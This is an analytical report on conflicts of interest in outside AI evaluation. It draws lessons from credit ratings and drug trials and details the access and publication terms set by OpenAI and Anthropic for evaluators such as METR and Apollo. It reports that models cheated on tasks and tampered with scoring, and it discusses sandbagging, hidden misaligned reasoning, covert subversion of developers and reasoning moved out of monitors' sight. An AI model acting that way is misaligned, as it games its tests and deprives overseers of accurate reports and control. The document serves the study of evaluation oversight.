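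Mählmann's results fit two explanations, and both could apply to AI evaluation. The agency may become reluctant to upset an old client, or the client may learn which evidence impresses the agency and supply more of it, so that the rating improves even if the agency stays honest. A developer that goes through several rounds of testing with one evaluator could similarly learn to train a model that does well on that evaluator's tests.

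Defenders of the rating agencies argue that reputation should prevent this. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness*, a study of ratings paid for by issuers and by investors, summarises the argument: an agency's whole business depends on investors' trust, so no single fee is worth risking it. In the inequality, the loss from exposure would then outweigh everything else. The same study notes that several papers, including the one by Jiang and colleagues, nevertheless found that the business model affected ratings. Reputation may stop an agency from calling a hopeless bond safe but do little to prevent a shift of a fifth of a category.

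Charging the users of an assessment can also bias it. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports that ratings paid for by investors probably lean toward what those investors want, given the positions they hold, although scrutiny from sophisticated investors reduces the bias. A bank or insurer that paid for AI evaluations would also have preferences about the findings, though they would differ from a developer's.

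### Drug trials

Medicine has by far the largest body of evidence on paid research. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies funded in other ways. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

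Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the product worked. If half of the other studies favoured a product, about 64% of the sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. They couldn't tell whether sponsorship affected the reporting of harms, because only four papers covered it and their combined estimate was very imprecise.

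The sponsored studies did as well as the others on standard checks of method, and better at blinding (hiding from participants and researchers who is getting which treatment). Requiring evaluators to use sound methods would therefore not have removed the difference. The sponsored studies' conclusions also matched their results less often, so someone who read only the conclusions could think better of the product than the data supported.

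An obvious weakness of these comparisons is that companies might sponsor trials mainly of drugs they already expect to work. The same weakness applies to *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, which found that 92% of trials funded only by industry favoured the sponsor's product, compared with about 80% of those with mixed funding. The most cited trials are also a skewed sample, since people cite successes more often than failures.

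Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, found that drug companies test better drugs and choose weaker competitors, so simple comparisons mix several effects. She avoided much of this problem by looking at psychiatric drugs that different funders had tested against the same rivals. For example, the antidepressant Effexor did better than Prozac in twelve of the fourteen trials funded by its maker, Wyeth, and in one of the three trials with other funding. Across her whole sample, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its maker sponsored the trial, and it was 73% more likely to come out as the best drug in the trial.

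Most of the difference arose because trials that favoured the sponsor's drug were more likely to be published. The effect shrank once Oostrom added unpublished trials. She found no sign that sponsors had biased the design through dosage, length or choice of patients, although they could have done so in ways her data didn't capture. The effect was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance, which makes it harder to hide a bad result. Other norms changed in the same period, so registration may not explain the whole decline.

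For AI evaluation, this suggests that the power to withhold a report may matter more than influence over how the evaluator runs its tests. A developer could give ten evaluators complete freedom and still give a misleading picture by publishing only the four most favourable reports.

### Choosing a lenient evaluator

Clients can get favourable findings without any evaluator changing its judgement. Experts disagree in good faith about how to test a model and interpret the results, so a client can hire those whose methods or standards suit it.

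In a hypothetical case, ten evaluators would each give an honest estimate of how often a model's safeguards fail, and their estimates are 2%, 4%, 6% and so on up to 20%. The average is 11%. If the developer hires the three evaluators with the lowest estimates, the published average is 4%. All three would be reporting honestly, so investigators who looked for softened drafts would find none.

Some bond issuers shop for ratings by choosing the agencies likely to rate them favourably. *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?* estimated how generous each agency was toward a given firm, and found that new bonds were more likely to carry ratings from the agencies that were generous to their issuer. The pattern was strongest for bonds with only one rating. Issuers also often delayed less favourable ratings until after they had sold the bond. Shopping was more common for complex bonds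 that are hard to rate, presumably because honest opinions differ most on these. Bonds with inflated ratings were more likely to default later, though investors partly protected themselves by demanding higher interest.

A client can shop for a favourable evaluator only if it can guess what each one will find. In AI this is often easy, because evaluators publish their earlier work and methods. A developer can also start with a small pilot project and drop the evaluator if it doesn't like the result. Over time, evaluators that clients like can win more contracts, hire more staff and have more say in what counts as normal practice, while stricter ones stay small or leave the business. The field's findings would then drift toward what clients want, even if nobody in the field changed their opinions.

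Editorial control doesn't address this problem, because a lenient evaluator will still publish a lenient report. Disclosing the fee doesn't help much either. Random assignment, which Gujarat used, would remove the client's choice. Failing that, it would help readers to know which other evaluators the developer approached and why it turned them down.

The experience of S&P and of the audit firms that worked under both of Gujarat's systems suggests that assessors behave differently when their incentives change. The study of bond shopping shows that clients also choose among assessors. Both effects can occur in the same market, and a comparison of paid with unpaid AI evaluators could not separate them unless it followed the same evaluators over time.

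### How far the comparison with AI holds

When an AI developer chooses and pays its evaluator, the incentives are basically the same as in these cases. The evaluator benefits from being hired again, and the developer benefits from a reassuring report. AI testing also involves more judgement than measuring dust in a chimney, which makes it more like rating complex bonds, where ratings shopping was most common. The bias therefore probably favours the developer, but its size could differ a lot from any of these cases.

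AI evaluators have few potential clients. Gujarat had hundreds of plants that needed an audit, so an auditor that lost one could look for another. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, and losing one of them could cost a specialist evaluator a large share of its income. Each client therefore has more power over its evaluator than a Gujarati textile plant had over its auditor. AI evaluators are also few and well known, which partly offsets this power. Duflo and colleagues note that reputation works better in concentrated markets, but add that even very concentrated markets in the United States have failed to keep reports reliable without regulatory oversight. Evaluators with large grants, such as Epoch AI, are also less exposed to the loss of a client.

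Most dangerous AI capabilities also have no agreed limit, and developers set many of the thresholds themselves. Gujarat had legal pollution limits, and the suspicious number of readings just below them helped to reveal the false reports. Without such limits, an AI evaluator has less reason to push a particular number below a threshold, but it has more room to soften its wording, and outsiders can't look for a similar cluster of results. An accurate report may also have less effect. The dirtiest plants in Gujarat reduced their pollution because the regulator might cut off their electricity, whereas a developer that ignores a voluntary evaluation usually risks only bad publicity.

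The drug evidence applies better to developers' internal tests than to outside evaluations, because drug companies often run or design the trials they pay for. The finding about publication applies more directly to outside evaluations, since developers decide which outside results to mention in their system cards.

The biggest difference may be that AI results are hard to repeat. The engineering colleges in Gujarat could measure the same pollutant at the same chimney a few days after the auditor. A second AI evaluator may get a different version of the model, less time or weaker access, and may write its prompts differently. If the two evaluators disagree, these differences could explain why, even if neither softened its findings. Softening is therefore less likely to be exposed. In the illustrative example, lowering the chance of exposure from 10% to 2% raises the loss needed to deter softening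 from $23 million to $114 million.

Once a developer releases a model, thousands of outsiders can try to break it, and they could publicly prove an evaluator wrong within days if it called the safeguards strong. The evaluator takes much less risk by softening claims about how the developer trained the model, or how the model behaved before the company added safeguards, because outsiders can't check those claims without the developer's help.

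## How access and approval rights shape pre-release testing

Developers set most of the terms for testing their unreleased models. They decide whether a test happens, which version of the model the evaluator gets and for how long, what else the evaluator is told, and often whether the evaluator may publish. METR's tests of OpenAI's models are the best-documented examples, because METR attaches notes about the terms to its reports and OpenAI has published extracts from its contracts.

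### The invitation and the nondisclosure agreement

A developer can choose not to invite any outside evaluators to test a model before release. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, asked companies whether they had commissioned independent tests for dangerous capabilities before releasing a particular model. xAI answered no, though METR now lists it among the companies that have given it access, so that answer may be out of date. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, said it intended to share its model with outside evaluators but preferred not to name them. OpenAI, answering about its o3 model of April 2025, named METR, two other evaluators and the American and British government institutes. Readers can check OpenAI's answer against the evaluators' own reports but cannot check Zhipu's.

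An evaluator that accepts an invitation signs a nondisclosure agreement. The contract extracts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) let evaluators publish noncommercial research from their work if it reveals no confidential information and OpenAI approves it in writing beforehand. Confidential information includes the outputs of any unreleased model and anything the evaluator discovers by using one. One extract also makes the contract's terms confidential. Another ends most confidentiality obligations after two years, but not those covering trade secrets. OpenAI calls these extracts illustrative, so different evaluators may have signed different terms.

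A confidentiality clause like the one on contract terms might prevent an evaluator from explaining why a report never appeared. OpenAI evidently allows some disclosure, since METR's notes mention the agreement and the approval right. Readers can look for such a note in other reports, but its absence is only weak evidence that no such terms applied.

OpenAI offers to compensate all its outside assessors, in money or free model use, and says that payment never depends on the results. METR declines the money but still needs OpenAI's approval to publish. These terms are better than those of METR's first pilots. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that METR had no right during those pilots to tell outsiders anything it had found.

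### The model version and the time to test it

Evaluators usually test an unreleased model through an API, which lets their software send questions to the model while it stays on the developer's computers. Developers save many versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and the one they give evaluators may differ from the one they release.

OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (April 2025) reports that METR tested earlier checkpoints of both models over 15 days. METR caught o3 trying to cheat in about 1% of its task attempts. In one task that asked for faster code, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs. METR saw no sign in the outputs that o3 was deliberately underperforming, but OpenAI acknowledges that outputs wouldn't necessarily reveal this. To detect it, METR would probably have needed access to the model's internal reasoning, and it got that kind of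 access in later tests.

Testers sometimes find differences between model versions after release. *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"* (Gülen, 2025) reports that OpenAI had claimed a score of 25% for o3 on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of hard mathematics problems, but that Epoch AI's own test gave about 10%. OpenAI explained that it had tuned o3 for speed. Epoch AI could find this gap because it had both the problems and the public model. A gap between the public model and an early checkpoint that only METR had tested would be harder to find.

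Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that a developer also has a commercial reason to supply one version for testing and sell another, because the safest version may not be the most useful. They suggest giving every version an arbitrary identifier, which would let readers see whether the evaluator had tested the version on sale without revealing anything about how the model works.

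METR published an unusually detailed log of its test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, in November 2025:

- 4 November: METR got access to an early checkpoint.
- 5 November: It got access to that checkpoint's reasoning and sent OpenAI a list of questions.
- 7 November: It got access to a second checkpoint.
- 10 November: OpenAI answered the most important questions.
- 11 November: METR learned that the second checkpoint was the final one.
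- 12 November: METR learned that a bug might have affected this checkpoint and that it should ideally repeat its tests.
- 14 November: METR sent OpenAI a draft of its report.

METR says it collected all the results in the report after the warning about the bug, except for clearly marked results on the early checkpoint. So it had about two days to produce its main results before sending the draft, and a week before it published the report on 19 November. There is no sign of bad faith by OpenAI in the log, but a system card with only a mention of two weeks of testing would have been misleading. Readers need the dates and the name of the checkpoint to know how much testing the final model received.

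A company can also limit how deeply and how often an evaluator probes the model. In the Future of Life Institute survey, OpenAI said evaluators of o3 had higher usage limits than the public. The deepest access it gave them was to a version without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Neither OpenAI nor Zhipu reported letting evaluators train a model further or inspect its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

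Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret. If a company records the questions, they could end up in the training data, and later models would then score better without being more capable. According to Bucknall and colleagues, this worry is why o3 was tested only on a "semi-private" set of questions from the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI, rather than the fully secret set. OpenAI says it can agree not to keep records of a test where this is technically feasible. But METR could read GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's reasoning only by letting OpenAI keep records of the tests.

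### The information the company shares

Evaluators can't learn everything they need from a model's answers. A reassuring result means much less if, for example, the company's training taught the model to hide its reasoning. For o3, OpenAI gave METR some of its internal test results. By the time it tested GPT-5, in August 2025, METR was using an "assurance checklist", a set of questions for the developer. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that OpenAI's answers made METR more confident in its results.

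For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI assured METR that it hadn't artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that it knew of no evidence that would contradict METR's main results. METR wrote that it hadn't verified these statements and was assuming they were true.

METR estimated the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, meaning that the model completes tasks that take a skilled person that long half the time. METR based its finding of low risk partly on a projection that OpenAI's models would stay below 20 hours for the next six months. OpenAI had also given METR confidential information about the assumptions behind the 20-hour figure. METR disclosed that this information existed but not what it was, so readers have to trust METR on this step.

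METR depended on OpenAI's evidence even more in June 2026, when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated so often that its estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Excluding attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust, but it still concluded that the model's software and research skills were not significantly beyond the state of the art, citing other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend. That conclusion may well be correct, but it is closer to a review of OpenAI's evidence than to an independent measurement. Readers can see this only because METR listed what OpenAI had supplied and said which evidence it was relying on.

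### The company's review and the final text

METR notes at the start of its reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve them. According to a footnote, METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that the review was about confidentiality and intellectual property, not approving conclusions on risk. METR says it didn't change its conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review, and that it could freely publish anything that depended only on public information. But it says OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information, and that nobody should treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

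OpenAI says it checks publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, whereas METR's note mentions only confidentiality and intellectual property. Fact-checking can catch evaluators' mistakes, but a company could also use it to dispute whether it is accurate to call a safeguard weak. The contract extracts require the company's approval without limiting the grounds on which it may refuse. METR's narrower understanding may describe what happened, but an informal understanding gives METR little protection if the two organisations fall out.

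The approval right mainly affects findings that depend on non-public access. METR could publish a poor result from the released model without permission, because it could get the same result through public access. It would need permission to publish findings based on the model's hidden reasoning, internal incidents or an unreleased checkpoint, which are also the findings that outsiders are least able to reproduce. The extracts define an unreleased model as any version that the public can't use at the proposed date of publication, so results from an early checkpoint could stay confidential after the launch.

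METR's report on GPT-5 shows what OpenAI's review can remove. Lucas Sato of METR wrote that METR had removed details and specific wording of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report it had shared with OpenAI. He said the redactions did not affect METR's conclusions or tone. His account is believable because none of the listed items sounds like a finding about risk. Publishing such a list in the report itself would be better still, since readers can't tell how much a redaction matters without knowing what kind of material is missing.

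The company has more control over its own system card. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it has the final say over what goes into its system cards, though it shows evaluators its summaries of their work before release. The passage on METR in the o3 card is OpenAI's summary, with a link to METR's full report. When a system card gives only the company's summary, readers can't tell whether the evaluator would have summarised its findings the same way.

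Anthropic used a better arrangement when METR reviewed its reports on sabotage risk, the risk that its models could secretly undermine people's work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that METR saw drafts with and without the redactions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on a later model, also covers the redactions in the public version. The public still can't see the redacted text, but someone outside Anthropic has compared the two versions and can object if the redactions are misleading. METR reviewed Anthropic's written argument and didn't run its own tests, so these reviews don't show how Anthropic would treat an unwelcome test result.

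### The wish to be invited back

Hoping for future access can put the same pressure on METR as hoping for future fees puts on a paid evaluator. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* draws on the work of Meredith Whittaker, who argues that researchers who depend on industry infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that might endanger their access, even if nobody censors them.

METR relies on access from developers for most of its model evaluations. It marks 12 of the 15 reports on its list as partnerships with developers. The other three cover models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that let anyone download their models. METR could also test OpenAI's models without a partnership, but only after release, when the results could no longer affect the decision to release them. It would also lack the models' raw reasoning, the unrestricted versions and OpenAI's answers to its questions.

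An evaluator that wants to be invited back might soften its wording, choose not to ask for another week of testing, or avoid subjects that need more cooperation than the company seems willing to give. METR left sabotage inside AI companies out of its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, partly because a convincing assessment might need much deeper collaboration with the developer. That is a sound scientific reason, but it also shows how access can narrow what an evaluator studies, even without pressure on its findings.

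METR's notes are friendly in tone. METR calls the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation "an excellent step forward" in the same footnote that describes OpenAI's power to block METR's conclusions. METR may believe this, since it wants to develop better forms of outside testing and has to begin with imperfect ones, but an evaluator worried about being invited back could write the same thing.

There is also evidence that reliance on access doesn't strongly restrain evaluators' criticism. METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's argument didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's list includes a partnership on Claude Opus 5.5 that September, so the criticism didn't end its access to Anthropic's models. METR also reported, in a post that OpenAI had to approve, that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any public model it had tested with the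 same software, so the approval process evidently lets some embarrassing findings through. It's harder to know whether METR would have asked for more, or written more, if it had a guaranteed right to return.

### Control over infrastructure

Evaluators can also depend on others for computing power, data and funding. Seven researchers from Oxford, the Centre for AI Security and Access and the University of the Witwatersrand studied this wider dependence in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* Their framework, PAAI, has four dimensions:

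- Power: who decides what to test and how (design authority), and who controls the computing, data, funding and model access (infrastructure authority).
- Access: the terms on which the evaluator can use those resources, including how long they last and whether it can renew them.
- Adequacy: whether the evaluation is rigorous enough and suits the places where people will use the system.
- Independence: whether the evaluator can choose what to test, publish its findings and continue the work without someone else's approval.

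The researchers applied the framework to twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. Two criticised existing evaluations or evidence without running models, and another two had no African author in a design or analysis role. In the other eight, the researchers could rate how independently the African participants could run evaluations.

| Design authority | Infrastructure authority | Projects | Independence |
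|---|---|---|---|
| External | External | Government institutes' multilingual test | None |
| Partly African | External | Kenya's part in the institutes' test of AI agents | Minimal |
| African | External | Uhura, AfroBench, IrokoBench | Partial |
| African | Partly African | Lelapa AI | Partial |
| African | African | Sunbird AI, SAfriSenti | High |

Participants who designed the evaluation had at most partial independence unless they also controlled the infrastructure. IrokoBench, a set of language tests, had African designers but relied on five short-term sources of computing credits. When such credits run out, the designers may be unable to test the next generation of models.

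The researchers looked at three joint testing exercises that an international network of government institutes held between November 2024 and July 2025. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya moved from labelling answers in the second exercise to designing tasks on fraud and phishing in the third, but the researchers found no record of it running a model. They found no record of Canada, a wealthier country, doing so either, so national wealth can't fully explain who ran the models.

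The study counts the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence, which makes the finding less striking. As the researchers acknowledge, some link between independence and control over infrastructure follows from the definitions. They also worked from public documents, so they couldn't see private contract terms or tell whether Kenya and Canada had wanted to run models.

The study's treatment of grants is a more serious weakness for judging funders' influence. It counts infrastructure paid for by a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control, because the funder can't withdraw the money at will during the grant. It counts free credits from a technology company as only partly under the evaluator's control. But a funder can decline to renew a grant. If the researchers had treated grants like credits, Sunbird AI would no longer be classed as having full authority over its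 infrastructure and would probably lose its high independence rating. SAfriSenti, which used its university's hardware, paid cloud services and volunteers, would then be the only project rated highly independent.

None of the twelve projects in the study had documented access to an unreleased model, so the study provides little evidence of how far OpenAI's terms constrain METR. By the study's criteria, though, METR's pre-release tests would probably rate as partially independent. METR designs its tests and chooses its methods, but OpenAI controls the model and could decline to supply the next one.

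### What confidentiality justifies

Developers have good reasons to keep some things secret. Bucknall and colleagues note that the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to train, and anyone who stole the weights would get most of that value for free. Competitors could also copy details of a model's design or training, and criminals could use a description of its safeguards to get around them. Training data may contain private information. METR itself thinks it very reasonable for companies to check reports for accidental leaks of sensitive technical details.

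These reasons justify keeping the weights on the company's computers and screening the people who test a version without safeguards. They also justify a right to redact specified kinds of information, such as training methods or instructions for defeating a safeguard. A company can reasonably keep a product secret until launch, though this reason mostly disappears once the product is on sale. Other motives for secrecy deserve less sympathy. Bucknall and colleagues observe that secrecy about training data can also help a developer avoid liability for breaching copyright or mishandling data.

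A short testing period is more likely to be due to the launch schedule than to confidentiality, since an evaluator that has kept a secret for two weeks can usually keep it for four. Confidentiality also doesn't justify hiding which version the evaluator tested, because an arbitrary identifier reveals nothing secret. OpenAI has already published examples of its contract terms, so it would lose little by letting evaluators publish the terms they signed.

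The approval right is harder to judge when a conclusion depends on confidential information. METR dealt with this in its 20-hour projection by stating the conclusion and disclosing that confidential information supported it, without revealing that information. A contract could give evaluators the right to do this every time. The company could then remove the confidential information but not the conclusion, and the evaluator could tell readers what kind of information was missing and whether it mattered.

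## The terms of embedded evaluation at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic agreed not to block METR's reports about it. OpenAI had kept the power to block reports on METR's earlier pre-release tests. On 16 November OpenAI announced a pilot with four embedded evaluators on tighter terms. Both companies choose their own evaluators. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* says that both had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open.

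The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR publicly asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic's terms come fairly close to meeting these requests, but OpenAI's fall short, particularly on interviews.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Six METR employees now have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, adds that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment (making models behave as their developers intend). METR's earlier visits were smaller. In March 2026, METR reported that one staff member had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's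 systems for monitoring its own AI agents.

METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic compares METR's access with that of its risk assessment teams, who may see less than the researchers who train the models.

METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic is developing a system with three tiers:

- First tier: the evaluator carries out a narrow investigation and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and has already published a pilot review of the previous report.
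- Second tier: the evaluator gets more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can challenge in public. Reuters names no organisation in this tier.
- Third tier: the evaluator gets employee-like access, with publication rights similar to those in the second tier. METR is in this tier.

Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after the current review. Starting with a small project is sensible, but whether SecureBio gains these rights and access now depends on Anthropic's opinion of a report that Anthropic can also block. SecureBio therefore has the same reason to soften its findings as an evaluator hoping for another contract, though there is no sign that it has done so. Anthropic could remove much of this pressure by publishing its criteria for expanding access and publication rights in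 advance.

Anthropic is also working with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, and is in talks with Hugging Face. The company says its partnerships other than the one with METR are at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

METR's publication rights are strong by the standards of the field. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or the company's practices, and can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories. CNA gives customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture as examples, so there may be other categories. METR can tell readers what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the information.

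Architecture is the category most likely to conceal something important. Many safety teams monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before answering. A developer could redesign its model to do more of this reasoning in internal numbers that nobody can read, which researchers call "neuralese". The new design would be a valuable trade secret, but it would also seriously reduce oversight. Reuters' source on earlier dealings with the companies called this kind of overlap a key sticking point, because information that companies consider crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks.

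If METR learned of such a change, it could presumably report that oversight had weakened and that Anthropic had removed the technical explanation. But METR can only object to the redaction of something it has seen, and if it never sees the architecture, it may not find out about the change. The limit on access therefore restricts METR more here than the redaction right does.

The reported terms also leave out how long METR can stay and whether Anthropic can end the arrangement early. This matters because a right to publish without approval is worth less if the company can respond to a harsh report by ending METR's access.

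### OpenAI's four assessments

In *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, Constantin (2026) reported on 22 September that OpenAI had published four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work, including time to fix problems before findings are published. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* then named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the pilot's assessors. Each has a separate task, and their terms differ so much that a right held by one may not apply to the others.

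Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive the people who build and use them, has the most fully described agreement. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months. According to thezvi, who quotes OpenAI's post and Apollo's announcement at length, Apollo will assess four claims about subversion, meaning covert action by a model against its developers' intentions:

- OpenAI's training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
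- Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
- The models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
- OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

For the first stage, OpenAI will provide selected models (including unreleased ones), training data, test results, records of changes to training, and behaviour its monitoring systems have flagged. Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on the remaining subjects. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property. Those grounds are broad, but Apollo will list the questions it couldn't assess.

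METR's task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. METR can take samples from saved versions of the model, its attempts at tasks, and the monitoring records. It sets its own priorities within the selected run, so it has operational independence over a small area.

OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the scope is "less expansive" than METR's proposal for an alignment assessment, which called for a broad survey of misaligned behaviour. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, giving the Hugging Face attack as an example. OpenAI and METR have preliminarily agreed on a second, broader assessment of the company's monitoring systems but have not settled its scope. It would follow a three-week test of those systems by METR and Redwood Research staff earlier in the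 autumn.

Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Its access includes selected unreleased models, but thezvi reports that it won't be able to publish results about internal-only models. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow this with about eight weeks of work in early 2027, with more models, deeper access to the tests, and information on how the results affect release decisions. That information could be particularly useful, since good tests don't help much if managers ignore the results when a launch is due.

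Goodfire's role is closer to consulting than to outside assessment. It specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and will use its own software to monitor and debug OpenAI's training runs. OpenAI says the findings are primarily for its own researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements, though Goodfire will also publish some as the work progresses. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and that seems right. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but outsiders wouldn't learn much about the company from an assessment written mainly for its staff.

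The Information, as cited by thezvi, reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned OpenAI down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but the possibility of a later offer gives Goodfire's shareholders a reason to want OpenAI to be happy with the company's work. An unsuccessful approach from a buyer doesn't breach the AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions.

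### Staff contacts, attestation and delay

Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of an assessor's team and can choose which employees the team speaks to. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI draws up a list of approved employees for Apollo. If anyone else contacts the assessors, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with that person. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

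Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if it has an attestation (a formal confirmation by OpenAI) or its own independent evidence. If OpenAI refuses to attest to something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

OpenAI has some good reasons for this rule. An employee may misunderstand a project, repeat a rumour or have a grudge against a manager, and a careful evaluator would want confirmation anyway. A formal statement also commits the company to a version of events that later evidence could contradict. But Apollo depends on OpenAI both for the attestation and for most of the records it could use instead, while journalists and financial auditors can look for confirmation wherever they like.

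OpenAI's redaction right covers confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion. OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the missing material affects its conclusions. METR has a similar right at Anthropic, but "confidential information" could cover far more than customer data, privileged documents and architecture.

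The OpenAI post also includes protocols for dispute resolution, disclosure of conflicts, cooling-off periods and "responsible disclosure periods". Responsible disclosure comes from software security, where a researcher who finds a flaw tells the company first and gives it time to fix the flaw before publishing. A short delay makes sense when the finding is a way to defeat a safeguard. There is much less reason to delay a finding that the company failed to investigate an incident, because nobody could exploit it. A delay with no fixed limit would also let the company hold back a report until the model was out of date.

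### The two programmes compared

In the table, "not reported" marks terms missing from the Reuters and Mother Jones accounts of the programmes. The companies' contracts or publications may still specify them.

| Term | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's risk assessment teams; no customer data, privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, data and records for each task; no internal Slack |
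| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices | A separate, narrower task for each assessor |
| Length | Not reported | Apollo: four months. Transluce: six weeks. METR and Goodfire: not reported |
| Choice of staff interviewed | Anthropic encourages staff to talk to METR; formal limits not reported | Apollo and Transluce: OpenAI approves them. METR and Goodfire: not reported |
| Payment | METR takes no fee, but accepts access and free model use | METR: as at Anthropic. Others: not reported |
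| Publication | No approval needed | Apollo: two reports. Transluce: nothing on internal-only models. Goodfire: some findings. METR's rights: not reported |
| Redaction | Narrow categories; METR can describe and dispute redactions | Apollo: confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo can explain the effect. Others: not reported |
| Delay before publication | Not reported | OpenAI's protocols cover it; length not reported |
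| Disputes | METR can object publicly to redactions; formal procedure not reported | OpenAI's protocols cover them; procedure not reported |
| Cooling-off period | Not reported | OpenAI's protocols cover it; length not reported |
| Termination | Not reported | Not reported |

The payment row takes METR's terms from its *Featured Research*. Payment terms for the other three assessors in OpenAI's pilot are missing, which is an important gap. OpenAI may well be paying some of them, since it generally offers to compensate outside assessors, but that offer doesn't establish the terms of their contracts.

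OpenAI does better than Anthropic on the number of evaluators it embeds. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter, which more than 100 people signed, asks companies to embed several organisations with different expertise and to let them report where their conclusions differ. OpenAI has four evaluators embedded or due to be embedded, but their tasks barely overlap, so they will have few chances to disagree. Anthropic has given deep access only to METR, so if METR overlooks a problem there, no second evaluator with similar access is likely to catch it.

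### If an employee reports a safety failure

To illustrate the differences, suppose an engineer privately tells an evaluator that colleagues switched off the company's AI-agent monitoring system for three days, and that the company never recorded this as an incident.

At Anthropic, the engineer can tell METR what happened, much as they would tell a colleague. METR's staff can then search internal systems for logs or messages about those three days. If these confirm the story, METR can publish that the monitoring stopped, that nobody recorded an incident, and how serious it considers the failure. Anthropic could require METR to remove a customer's name or a detail of the model's design, but the finding would stay in the report. Anthropic could also redact a lawyer's memo about the episode, though privilege in American law generally protects communications with lawyers and not the underlying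 facts.

The position is less clear if METR finds no records. None of the reported terms stops METR from publishing an employee's unconfirmed account, but METR would have to decide whether the employee was reliable and whether publication would identify them. The reported terms also don't include a promise that Anthropic won't punish an employee for what METR publishes.

The result would be different for Anthropic's other evaluators. SecureBio would need permission to publish, so Anthropic could keep the whole episode out of its report. A second-tier evaluator could publish the finding without permission, but its more limited access would make the finding harder to confirm.

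At OpenAI, the outcome depends first on whether the engineer is on Apollo's approved list. If not, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, and the engineer loses the privacy they wanted. Many people would end the conversation at that point, and Apollo would never hear about the failure.

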